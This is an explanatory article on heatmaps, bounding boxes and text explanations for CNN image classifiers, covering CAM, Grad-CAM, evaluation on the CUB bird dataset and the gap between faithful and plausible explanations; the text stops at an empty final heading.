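# Heatmaps, bounding boxes and text as explanations of a CNN's image classifications

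## What a heatmap, a bounding box and a sentence can each explain

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is an image model that applies small learned filters across a picture and uses their responses to compute a score for each class. CNNs were the standard way to classify photographs for years and are still widely used, although a newer design, the transformer, has replaced them in some tasks. A CNN classifier outputs a label and a number, but no reason for the label. Researchers who want a reason mostly use three forms of explanation. A heatmap colours each part of the image by its estimated importance to the score. A bounding box is a rectangle that marks a region of the image. A text explanation gives reasons for the label in a sentence.

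Suppose a CNN correctly labels a photograph "western grebe". A heatmap might highlight the head and upper neck. A box might enclose the whole bird, or only its head. A sentence might state that this is a western grebe because it has a long white neck, a pointy yellow beak and a red eye. That sentence comes from *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016), which presents an early system for writing such justifications. The paper points out that an ordinary captioning program might describe a large bird in the water with a white neck and a black back, a description that fits a Laysan albatross equally well. The red eye distinguishes the two. An explanation in the paper's sense therefore has to be true of this particular photograph, as a description is, and also specific to the species, as a definition is.

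The heatmap may cover the eye and the box may contain it, but only the sentence gives the eye's red colour as a reason for the classification. But the sentence doesn't guarantee that the eye affected the CNN's score, which could have come from the neck or the water.

### From pixels to a class score

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. The first layer of a CNN moves a small filter, say five pixels by five, across this grid. At each position, it multiplies the pixel values by the filter's weights and adds the products to get the filter's response. These responses form a grid called a feature map. Later layers apply filters to the feature maps of the layer before, so a filter deep in the network draws on a larger patch of the photograph and can respond to something more complicated than an edge. The weights are set by training, not by hand, so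 if a filter for red eyes arises, it has no label to identify what it detects.

Feature maps get coarser deeper in the network. For a standard input of 224 by 224 pixels, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives typical grids of 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 for the deepest maps, and 56 by 56 for shallower ones that pick up edges and textures. At 7 by 7, each cell corresponds to a block 32 pixels wide, which could hold a grebe's whole head if the bird is small in the frame. Many heatmap methods use the deep maps, because their patterns are closest to the classes, and then stretch the result to the size of the photograph, which produces the smooth blobs in the finished heatmap. A blob centred on the eye is therefore weak evidence that the network relied on the eye rather than the bill beside it.

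The last step is simple arithmetic, at least in the design that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, analysed. The network averages each of the deepest feature maps over all positions and takes a weighted sum of the averages:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k$$

Here $F_k$ is the average of feature map $k$, $w_k^c$ is the learned weight that links that map to class $c$, and $S_c$ is the class score. A function named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

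$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

In a made-up case with two feature maps and two classes, one map responds to white necks and averages 0.5, and the other responds to red eyes and averages 0.2. For "grebe" the weights are 2 and 3, which gives a score of 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6. For "albatross" they are 2 and −1, which gives 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.69 for the grebe and 0.31 for the albatross. The neck contributes more to the grebe's score than the eye does, but it contributes the same 1.0 to the albatross's score, so the whole difference between the two scores comes from the eye.

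Averaging discards position information, so class activation maps, a kind of heatmap, use the feature maps from just before that step, which still contain it. Many older CNNs instead end in fully connected layers, which mix all positions together. Zhou and colleagues note that the ability to locate objects is lost in these layers.

### The bird, the region and the property

Readers can easily take a heatmap as answering three questions at once: where the bird is, which region the score depended on, and which property of that region mattered. Anyone can check the first answer by looking at the photograph, but the other two are facts about the classifier and can't be checked that way.

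The best evidence for a label can lie outside the object itself. This is a problem for weakly supervised localisation, which tries to find an object's position with a model trained only on image labels, not boxes. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) give the example of a duck. Duck photographs show water more often than they show the duck's feet, so water can be better evidence for the label "duck" than feet are. The researchers prove that localisation then fails even for a model that has the exact probability of "duck" given each patch of the picture and marks every patch above some threshold as part of the duck. If a patch of water scores higher than a patch of foot, no threshold will include the foot and exclude the water. A heatmap that highlighted the water would be a poor guide to the duck's position, but it could still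 accurately explain the classifier's score.

Boxes are harder to interpret than they look, because a box can come from a person who drew it round the bird, from a program that cut it out of a heatmap, or from a separate model that searched for a phrase like "red eye". The rectangle looks the same each time. What researchers usually measure is its agreement with a box that a person drew, using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

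$$\mathrm{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. The usual pass mark is 0.5, which is lenient to allow for the imprecision of boxes that people draw. A box shifted sideways by a third of its width still has an IoU of exactly 0.5 with its old position. But a box drawn tightly round the grebe's head, inside a human box ten times its area, has an IoU of 0.1 and fails, even if the classifier's score depended only on the head. A high IoU is evidence that a method can locate birds, but not that it explains a classification.

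A heatmap can mark exactly the right region without showing which property of that region mattered. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) computed a heatmap for a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. It highlighted the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but could not show whether their colour or shape had mattered, or how much they had counted compared with the feathers. Their heatmaps also highlighted the head or upper body almost regardless of the species, so pointing to the head explains little. The researchers then split the heatmap into contributions from individual filters and collected image patches for which each filter had mattered most. In this analysis, the most relevant feature was the dotted texture of the plumage. The feature names ("dots", "red spot") are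 the researchers' own interpretation of the patches, so the method still relies on human judgement, but the patches give people much more to go on than the heatmap alone.

In *TextCAM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) give a cleaner demonstration, though it rests on just two images. They rendered scenes with red or blue cubes and balls, kept one image network fixed, and trained two small classifiers on top of it, one for shape and one for colour. Given a red ball, the two classifiers produced nearly identical heatmaps centred on the ball, so the heatmaps did not show which score concerned shape and which concerned colour. Their method, which attaches words to the feature maps, returned "ball" for the shape classifier and "red" for the colour classifier.

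"Why a grebe?" and "why a grebe and not an albatross?" can have different answers. In the made-up example above, a heatmap of the grebe score would be strongest on the neck, which doesn't rule out the albatross. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, call the two kinds of question pointwise and contrastive, and observe that most heatmap methods, and most ways of evaluating them, address only the pointwise kind. They also find no consensus on what heatmaps are for. A birder who wants to hear about the red eye is asking a contrastive question, so an ordinary heatmap can be correct and still not answer it.

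A sentence can express both the property and the contrast, but it gives no location unless someone links its phrases to regions of the image, which researchers call grounding. It may also describe the image without giving the reason for the classification. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) tests an earlier text method on photographs of several objects. For the label "person", that method returned features such as the shape of a sedan, because it worked from the whole image and a car dominated the scene.

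### Faithful, plausible, justified

The standard terms for this problem come from research on language models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can be one without being the other. In one of their examples, a separate text generator learns from explanations written by people. Its output will tend to be plausible because the training rewards that, but nothing in the procedure makes it faithful.

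Hendricks and colleagues distinguish introspection explanations, which report how a model arrives at its output, from justification explanations, which describe how the visible evidence fits the label. In their example, an introspection explanation says that this is a western grebe "because filter 2 has a high activation", and a justification explanation says that it is one "because it has red eyes". They say they chose justification because it may be more useful to people without expertise in computer vision. That is reasonable, since someone learning to identify birds can look for red eyes but has no use for filter 2. But a justification can be correct about both grebes and the photograph and still be unrelated to the computation that produced the label. Someone who wants to know whether the classifier will fail on a grebe with its eye closed needs an introspection explanation.

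Heatmaps are not faithful by default either, even though a method computes them from the classifier itself, and viewers cannot judge their faithfulness by eye. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings measure only plausibility, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system for text that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with it, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Conversely, a heatmap that looks implausible is not necessarily a sign of a fault. *GLIMPSE* (2025), on heatmaps for vision-language models (models that take images and text together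 and can answer in text), describes cases where the answer is right although the heatmap differs from where people look, for instance because the surface and lines of a sports court identify the game as well as the players do.

The remaining option is to test the explanation by changing the input. Erasing a region that a heatmap marks as important should change the output, and erasing an unmarked region should not. Such tests rest on assumptions, for example that parts of an input contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg expect any explanation method to fail in some cases, because an explanation simplifies what it explains, and they would rather measure degrees of faithfulness than give a yes-or-no verdict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can assess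 it only through proxies, and different proxies can lead to different conclusions.

### The birds in the experiments

Most experiments on bird explanations use one photo collection, Caltech-UCSD Birds 200-2011, or CUB. Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, gathered 11,788 images of 200 species from the photo site Flickr and paid online workers to filter and annotate them. Most species have about 60 photographs. Birds suit these experiments because they share the same basic parts, while some pairs of species, including many sparrows, look almost the same even to expert birders. The usual split gives 5,994 images for training and 5,794 for testing. Caltech warns on the dataset's page that some of the photographs also appear in ImageNet, the large collection many CNNs train on first, so a network may already have trained on part of the test set.

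Each photograph in CUB comes with one box around the bird and the positions of 15 body parts. Each position is a single point, the median of five workers' clicks, with a note of whether the part is visible. Because the parts have no boxes, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) had to use these points, which fall only roughly on each part, to check whether the box for a phrase was in the right place. Workers also filled in 312 yes-or-no attributes per image, most of them about the colour, pattern or shape of a particular part. These annotations describe the bird and don't record what any classifier relied on, so agreement with them cannot by itself show that an explanation is faithful.

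*Learning Deep Representations of Fine-grained Visual Descriptions* (2016), a paper on matching images to text, added the sentences five years later. Online workers wrote ten for every image (Hendricks and colleagues, in 2016, mention five). They were asked to describe the bird's visual appearance in at least ten words and to leave out the background, what the bird was doing, and its species, even if they recognised it. Nobody told them the species, but they got a diagram naming the body parts so that non-birders could write about a tarsus. Workers who mentioned a grebe's red eye did so because it was noticeable, and describing only the white neck would have followed the instructions just as well.

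## Class activation maps turned into boxes around birds

A class activation map (CAM) comes from the same arithmetic as the class score, done in a different order. Zhou and colleagues posted the method in December 2015. Let $f_k(x,y)$ be the response of feature map $k$ at position $(x,y)$. Zhou and colleagues replace each average $F_k$ with the plain sum over positions, which only rescales the scores. With the same weights as before, the score for class $c$ is then

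$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$$

The order of the two sums makes no difference to the total. Adding over feature maps first gives

$$S_c = \sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y), \qquad M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

and $M_c$ is the CAM. It has one number for each cell of the grid, and these numbers add up to the class score. (Zhou and colleagues set the constant term in the score to zero.) Each class has its own weights, so one photograph yields a different map for each class. For a picture of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" the flat lower part.

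The map is exact, but it covers only the network's last step. It shows how much each cell contributes to the score, but not how much each pixel behind that cell contributes.

### From a map to a box

To get a box, Zhou and colleagues keep every part of the map with a value above 20% of the map's maximum, take the largest connected piece, and draw the tightest rectangle around it. A grid of nine cells is enough to show how much the box depends on the 20% threshold.

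Suppose a network has two feature maps. One responds to heads, with a 4 in the top-centre cell and a 1 in the centre. The other responds to branches, with a 3 at the bottom left. For the species in question, the weights are 2 and −1:

$$2\begin{pmatrix}0&4&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix} - 1\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\3&0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&8&0\\0&2&0\\-3&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The cells of the CAM sum to 8 + 2 − 3 = 7. The class score, computed the usual way, is 2 × 5 − 1 × 3, which is also 7.

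Suppose the bird fills the centre column, so the true box has three cells. A threshold of 20% of the maximum is 1.6, so the box includes the 8 and the 2. It covers two of the three true cells and nothing else, for an IoU of 2/3. At 50% the threshold is 4, so the box includes only the 8 and the IoU is 1/3. With the usual pass mark of 0.5, the first box passes and the second fails, although the network, photograph and map are the same.

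### What the first boxes achieved

Zhou and colleagues tested the boxes on ImageNet, in a task that allows five guesses per photograph and requires both the right label and a good enough box. Their best entry used a network trained without any boxes and had an error of 37.1%, close to the 34.2% of AlexNet, a CNN trained on human-drawn boxes. Input gradients, an older kind of heatmap that measures how strongly the score reacts to a small change in each pixel, had an error of 46.4%.

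The comparison makes the CAM look a little better than it was, though. The 37.1% entry used its five guesses on only three classes, with a tight and a loose box for each of the top two and a loose one for the third. With the basic method, the error was 42.9%. AlexNet was also an old design by then. GoogLeNet, the CNN that Zhou and colleagues had adapted, had an error of 26.7% when trained on boxes. In a like-for-like comparison, training without boxes therefore raised the error by about 16 percentage points.

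Removing some of GoogLeNet's last layers gave a grid of 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7. Localisation error on the validation images fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, although classification got slightly worse. Averaging each feature map also worked better than taking its maximum, which gave an error of 45.3%. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that a maximum rewards the network for finding one distinctive part of the object, while an average rises with every distinctive part it finds.

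Zhou and colleagues kept the features learned on ImageNet and trained only a linear classifier on the birds of CUB. The CAM boxes reached an IoU of 0.5 on 41.0% of the birds, against 5.5% by chance. Chance is a weak baseline here because photographers tend to put the bird in the middle. Choe and colleagues later scored a round blob placed at the centre of every photograph, without using a network, and it passed on 59.7% of CUB. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the blob was scored at the best possible threshold and Zhou and colleagues' maps were not, but the blob's score still makes 41.0% look much less impressive.

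Although most of the CAM boxes failed the IoU test, cropping to them still improved classification. The CNN classified 63.0% of the birds correctly from full photographs. When Zhou and colleagues cropped the training and test photographs to the CAM boxes, accuracy rose to 67.8%, nearly two thirds of the way to the 70.5% achieved with the true boxes. Presumably many of the failed boxes still contained enough of the bird to identify it.

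### Why a good box is weak evidence about the classifier

That result points to a mismatch between classifying a bird and drawing a box around it. The classifier is trained to identify the species, and it may need only the head to do that. If so, a box drawn from a faithful heatmap would fail the IoU test, like the box around the grebe's head. A box drawn from a heatmap spread evenly from bill to tail would pass, even though that heatmap would misrepresent what the classifier used.

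Bae, Noh and Kim, in *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, traced some of the shrinkage to the averaging step. In their example, one feature map responds to a bird's head and another to its body. The two have similar peaks, but the body covers more cells, so the averages are 2.5 for the head and 9.9 for the body. Training compensates with weights of 0.04 for the head and 0.01 for the body, so the two parts contribute almost equally to the score (0.100 and 0.099). In the CAM, however, the weights multiply the individual cells, so the head's values are roughly four times the body's. A threshold at 20% of the maximum then removes all but the strongest cells of the body, and the box shrinks toward the head. Someone looking at that box would conclude that the head decided the classification, although the body contributed almost equally. The error comes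 from applying the threshold to draw the box, since the map itself is still exact in this case.

One of their remedies shows that improving the boxes can make the map less faithful to the classifier. Feature maps with negative weights should respond to the background, but Bae and colleagues found that on CUB and ImageNet they overlapped the object about as much as those with positive weights did. They therefore set the negative weights to zero when drawing the map, which improved the boxes. In the nine-cell example, this would turn the −3 into 0. The cells would then sum to 10, although the classifier's score is still 7, and the map would no longer show the evidence against the species.

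In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) followed a CAM network as it trained on CUB. Its boxes were best within the first few epochs (passes through the training photographs) and then got worse, while its accuracy at naming birds kept improving almost to the end. The classifier was more plausibly learning to rely on smaller, more telling parts of the bird. If box quality tracked how well a heatmap explained the classifier, the explanations would have to get worse as the classifier got better.

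### The pointing game

The pointing game, introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), is a simpler test that needs no threshold. It uses only the hottest point of the heatmap, which counts as a hit if it lies on an object of the named class and as a miss otherwise. Accuracy is hits divided by hits plus misses, averaged over the classes. The original rules allow a margin of 15 pixels around the object, because some CAMs are only seven cells across. In the nine-cell example, the hottest cell is the 8 at the top centre, which lies inside the true box, so the map scores a hit.

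The pointing game is informative only when scenes are crowded. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5%, and CAMs scored 80.8%. On a harder subset, with small objects and at least one other class in view, the centre scored 42.6% and CAMs 61.9%. CUB is much easier. Murtaza and colleagues found that the hottest point of the CAM fell inside the bird's box in 98.0% of the test photographs, so the game can barely distinguish a good heatmap from a mediocre one there.

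A method that points accurately at an object can also draw poor boxes around it. The most accurate pointing method in the 2016 paper was a contrastive map, which subtracts the evidence for "not an elephant" from the evidence for "elephant". It scored 85.1% on PASCAL VOC. When the researchers used it to draw boxes on ImageNet, it failed on 57.0% of the photographs, compared with 38.7% without the subtraction. The subtraction presumably leaves only the most distinctive spots, which are good for pointing but too small for a box.

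The pointing game and IoU both measure agreement with human annotations, but researchers treat them as tests of faithfulness. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025), for example, lists both as measures of fidelity, alongside tests that delete pixels.

An experiment on brain scans shows that a better pointing score can't replace a faithfulness test. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a CNN to tell three kinds of tumour apart, once in the ordinary way and once with an added reward for heatmaps that stay consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. With the added reward, the hottest point fell on the tumour in 36.0% of scans, up from 27.2%. On three faithfulness tests that alter the image, one score improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The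 experiment used one dataset and one random seed, so it doesn't establish how often pointing and faithfulness scores diverge.

### Did later methods beat the CAM?

Between 2016 and 2019, several groups tried to make the boxes cover more of the object. Most of their methods work by hiding, during training, the evidence the network relies on most, so that it learns to use other parts of the object too. Hide-and-Seek, for instance, blanks out random patches of the photograph, and ADL erases the strongest responses inside the network. Published results improved quickly, and on CUB the share of photographs with both the right species and a good box rose from 49.4% to 62.3%.

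Choe and colleagues argued in 2020 that most of this progress was illusory. A method trained only on image labels still has settings to choose, including the threshold. Earlier papers had chosen them in different ways, some by looking at the test set, which amounts to using boxes without admitting it. To compare the methods fairly, the researchers reran CAM and five later ones, giving each the same three CNN designs, 30 random combinations of settings, and the same held-out photographs with boxes for picking the best combination. For CUB, they collected 1,000 new bird photographs for this, five per species. They then used the threshold that worked best for each method.

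CAM averaged 63.8% over three datasets, 0.2 points behind Hide-and-Seek, the best later method. On CUB alone, CAM averaged 68.8%. ADL beat it by 2.0 points and Hide-and-Seek by 1.9, while the other three methods scored below CAM. Even those gains were inconsistent across CNNs, with Hide-and-Seek 5.2 points better than CAM on one and 4.4 points worse on another. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the episode a scandal.

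The extended version of the study, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), shows that researchers had applied the thresholds inconsistently. Zhou and colleagues divided each map by its maximum before applying the 20% threshold. Other groups first shifted the map so that its lowest value became 0. For CutMix, one of the five later methods, the paper described one of these procedures and the code used the other. The choice matters in the nine-cell example, where shifting and rescaling turns −3 into 0, the empty cells into 0.27, 2 into 0.45 and 8 into 1. A threshold of 0.2 now keeps every cell except the bottom left, so the box grows to cover the whole grid and the IoU drops from 2/3 to 1/3.

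The extended study also scored CUB pixel by pixel, which avoids turning the maps into boxes. With shifted maps, no later method beat CAM's average score on the birds. With maps divided by their maximum, three of the five did, by at most 1.1 points. Differences this small are weak evidence that one method is better, since a change in the rescaling can reverse them.

CUB is an awkward test because every photograph shows a bird, so the network can learn to tell species apart without learning to tell a bird from its background. Choe and colleagues suspect that this is why the networks concentrate on parts of the bird. In about two thirds of the runs with random settings, the boxes on CUB were worse than the centred blob.

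They also trained a simple model directly on the boxes for the 1,000 held-out bird photographs. It passed on 92.0% of CUB, against 70.8% for the best weakly supervised results. One or two boxes per species were enough for about the same score. Drawing a few hundred boxes by hand in an afternoon is therefore a better way to get boxes around birds, and the remaining reason to derive them from a classifier is to learn about the classifier.

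### Choosing the threshold without boxes

In a 2025 conference paper, Murtaza and colleagues objected that even Choe and colleagues' protocol allowed too much help, because someone who has no boxes can't use them to select a model, let alone to pick the threshold that works best on the test set. They instead selected the model by its classification accuracy and used a standard algorithm, Otsu's method, to set the threshold from the values in each map. With these changes, the CAM result on CUB fell from 70.4% to 29.4%.

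Most of the drop seems to come from the threshold. In the paper's supplementary results, models selected by classification accuracy reach 67.0% when the best threshold is restored.

They tuned instead on pseudo-boxes, which are rough boxes produced by an existing program. With boxes from a region proposal network, a model trained to find objects of any kind, CAM recovered to 68.9%. With boxes from Selective Search, an older program that merges similar-looking patches and involves no training, it reached only 22.8%. So the protocol works if the pseudo-boxes are good, and the region proposal boxes were very good. Their average IoU with the true boxes was 0.71 on the validation photographs, while the CAM boxes they helped to tune averaged 0.57 on the test photographs. The region proposal network had also been trained on human-drawn boxes, though not on boxes for these birds. The protocol is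 therefore realistic for someone who already has such a network, but the result hardly shows that image labels alone are enough.

The same method, on the same bird photographs, has thus produced very different results:

| Study | CNN | Source of the threshold | Birds boxed at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | GoogLeNet variant | Fixed at 20% of the maximum | 41.0% |
| Choe and colleagues | VGG / Inception / ResNet | Best value on the test boxes | 71.1% / 62.1% / 73.2% |
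| Murtaza and colleagues | ResNet | Best value on the test boxes | 70.4% |
| Murtaza and colleagues | ResNet | Pseudo-boxes from a region proposal network | 68.9% |
| Murtaza and colleagues | ResNet | Each map's own values (Otsu) | 29.4% |

The studies use different networks and training, so the threshold doesn't explain every difference in scores in the table. But a score for CAM boxes is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold rule used to draw them.

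Murtaza and colleagues also recommend reporting the average IoU, because under a pass mark a box at 0.51 counts the same as a perfect one. Spatial-Aware Token, a transformer-based method from 2023, boxed 92.1% of CUB birds correctly by the usual test, but its average IoU was only 0.74. Later methods did eventually beat CAM on birds, as this one and two other transformer methods in the study scored well above it on both measures. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the methods themselves, because the underlying network had also changed.

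### Better boxes since 2025

Some newer work evaluates CAMs at more than one threshold. *Region-CAM* (2025), for example, compares its variant with three others on ImageNet across the whole range of thresholds and finds that its own performs best at every one.

Sabaghi and Oramas (2026) report in *TriLite* that their boxes pass on 98.5% of the birds in CUB, against 55.1% for CAM in their comparison. TriLite uses a frozen transformer that learned general visual features from 142 million images without labels. A small added module classifies each patch of the photograph as foreground, background or ambiguous, and the box comes from the foreground. In some of the remaining failures, a branch crosses the bird. The map correctly leaves out the branch but splits the bird into pieces, and the box encloses only one of them. Forcing a single box around all the pieces gained another 0.7 points.

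TriLite predicts the species in a separate single-layer branch that doesn't use the foreground map, so removing the box module would leave every species prediction unchanged. Its boxes therefore explain nothing about its classifications, and were never meant to, even though TriLite is one of the best bird localisers available.

Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, tested both how well maps located disease and how faithful they were to the classifier. Qiu multiplied a classifier's CAM by a second map, which marks patches that look unusual compared with the same position in other people's X-rays. The combined map located disease better than either the CAM or its gradient-based relative. It was also the least faithful of the three when Qiu covered patches of the image and recorded how the classifier's score changed, as one would expect, since the second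 map came from a network that the classifier does not use.

The choice of threshold also affected Qiu's results. Raising it from 50% to 70% of each map's range increased the share of CAM boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1 from 53% to 59%, but halved the share that reached 0.5, from 14% to 7%. The best threshold therefore depends on the IoU required. Qiu also moved each box without changing its size, to check how much of the score came from its position. On one set of X-rays, the CAM boxes scored clearly higher than the moved ones for only two or three of seven findings, depending on the network and the overlap measure.

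Localisation and faithfulness sometimes improve together. In *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, Kibria and Lafond (2026) trained two copies of a transformer to classify the birds in CUB, one of which they had first trained to write captions. The caption-trained copy's heatmaps lay closer to the annotated body parts and less on the background. Hiding the patches that its heatmaps marked as important also reduced its confidence faster, which is a sign of faithfulness. When the researchers hid the unimportant patches instead, the copy without caption training lost slightly less confidence. They could see this mixed result only because they scored the heatmaps' position separately from their effect on the classifier.

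## Grad-CAM, a heatmap for CNNs of any design

A CAM is exact because the network ends in an average of each feature map followed by one layer of weights. Many CNNs end differently. VGG-16, a widely used design from 2014, sends its last feature maps through fully connected layers, so no single weight links a feature map to a class. Getting a CAM from it requires replacing those layers with averaging and retraining, so the heatmap explains the retrained network instead of the original.

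Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this restriction. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) gets its weights from gradients and needs no retraining. They took the idea of using gradients from one older heatmap method and used another as a reference to evaluate Grad-CAM. Both older methods date from late 2013 and work on CNNs of any design.

### Nudging pixels and covering patches

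Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from an easy case. If a class score were a plain weighted sum of the pixel values, the size of each pixel's weight would give its importance. A CNN's score is more complicated than that, but close to a given photograph $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

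The weights $w$ are the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each pixel value. A colour pixel has three values and so three gradients, and the heatmap uses the one largest in absolute value. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, computes all of them in one backward pass through the network, so the method takes very little computation.

The heatmap shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributed. Suppose a score rises with the redness of a grebe's eye up to a redness of 5 and then levels off. In a photograph with a redness of 8, a small change of colour has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the eye stays dark in the heatmap, even though painting the eye black would remove everything it had added to the score. The heatmap also ignores the gradient's sign, so a pixel that counts against the species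 appears as bright as one that counts for it.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the heatmap to miss much of the object, so they used the heatmap's brightest 5% of pixels as a sample of the object's colours. A colour-segmentation program then found the rest of the object before they drew a box. Their localisation result on ImageNet is therefore partly due to that program.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, made larger changes. They covered part of a photograph with a grey square, recorded the probability of the correct label, then moved the square and repeated the process. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the most probable label became "tennis ball" if the dog's ball was still in view. In a photograph of a car, the feature map with the strongest response responded to lettering, but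 covering a wheel reduced the probability of the correct label most. The strength of a response is therefore a poor guide to what the label depends on, unless it is combined with a measure of how much that response matters to the class.

These occlusion maps are easy to interpret because they show how the output changed when part of the picture was covered, but they are slow to compute. Moving the square in eight-pixel steps across a 224 × 224 pixel photograph takes 28 × 28 = 784 runs of the network. The map also depends on the size of the square. Selvaraju and colleagues tried six sizes between 10 and 90 pixels and judged 35 a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. Covering one patch at a time can also miss redundant evidence. If either the eye or the beak is enough to identify a grebe, hiding one of them may hardly change the score, and the map will mark neither as important.

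### The calculation

Grad-CAM starts with an ordinary run of the network on the photograph, which gives the class score $S_c$ before softmax. A backward pass then goes only as far as the last convolutional layer. It gives a gradient for every cell of every feature map, the rate at which the score would change if that cell's response changed. Averaging these gradients over the $Z$ cells of feature map $k$ gives the map's weight:

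$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}$$

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with every negative value replaced by zero:

$$L_c(x,y) = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k(x,y)\right)$$

Software then stretches the result to the size of the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they want only the evidence for the class and expect negative cells to belong to other objects in the picture.

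In a network that ends in average pooling, this procedure produces the same heatmap as CAM, except that negative values are set to zero. Raising one cell of feature map $k$ by 1 raises the map's average by $1/Z$, and so raises the score by $w_k^c/Z$. This gradient is the same in every cell, so the average is $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c/Z$. In the nine-cell example from the discussion of CAMs, the weights 2 and −1 become 2/9 and −1/9. The cells with 8 and 2 become 8/9 and 2/9, and the −3 becomes −1/3, which the last step sets to zero. Dividing by the maximum to choose the colours removes the factor of nine, so the viewer sees the same map as before without the evidence against the species.

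Selvaraju and colleagues' results for GoogLeNet, which has this kind of ending, match the algebra. CAM and Grad-CAM have identical localisation errors, 60.09% with one guess per photograph and 49.34% with five.

In other networks the heatmap is only an approximation. For example, a feature map might have two cells with responses of 4 and 1, to which the fully connected layers give gradients of 3 and −1. To a first approximation, the first cell adds 4 × 3 = 12 to the score and the second subtracts 1. Grad-CAM weights both cells by the average gradient, 1, and displays them as 4 and 1, so the second cell appears to support the class although it counts against it. The inventors describe the weight as a "partial linearization" of the layers that follow. The cells of a CAM add up to the class score, but those of a Grad-CAM heatmap may not.

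In exchange, Grad-CAM applies more widely. The backward pass can start from any number that the network computes by differentiable steps, including the score of a word in a caption or of an answer to a question. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a network that answers questions about photographs what colour a fire hydrant was. The heatmap for "red" covered the hydrant's lower part, and the one for "yellow" covered its cap. Reversing the sign of the gradients gives a map of the evidence against a class. In the nine-cell example, this map would highlight only the branch.

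A heatmap can also be bright for a class to which the network gives almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, too slightly for a person to notice, until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM heatmaps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the two animals. The researchers present this as robustness, which is accurate when the heatmap is used to find objects. It is a limitation when the heatmap is used to explain a classification, because each heatmap is scaled to its own maximum and so doesn't show how low the probability of "boxer" had become.

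### The 14 by 14 grid and Guided Grad-CAM

The last feature maps of VGG-16 have 14 by 14 cells, each corresponding to a block 16 pixels wide in a standard photograph. This grid is too coarse for thin or small objects. When the researchers used Grad-CAM as a starting point for outlining objects, it missed the thin frames of bicycles. Shallower layers have finer grids, but their heatmaps located objects less well.

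Guided Grad-CAM gets its detail from guided backpropagation. Like Simonyan and colleagues' heatmap, this method carries gradients back to the pixels, but it discards the negative ones at each layer. The resulting picture looks like a fine line drawing of the photograph. To make Guided Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues stretch the coarse heatmap to full size and multiply the two pictures pixel by pixel. For the class "tiger cat", the product shows the cat's stripes, pointed ears and eyes, and leaves out the dog beside it.

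The detail is less informative than it looks because, as Selvaraju and colleagues point out, guided backpropagation produces nearly the same picture for "tiger cat" as for "boxer". The stripes come from this picture, which hardly depends on the class, so the difference between classes comes from the coarse heatmap. A viewer could easily conclude that the network called the animal a tiger cat because of its stripes, but the class-specific evidence only highlights a rough area that contains them. Randomisation tests, which scramble a network's weights to see whether its heatmaps change, later cast more doubt on guided backpropagation.

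### Boxes from Grad-CAM

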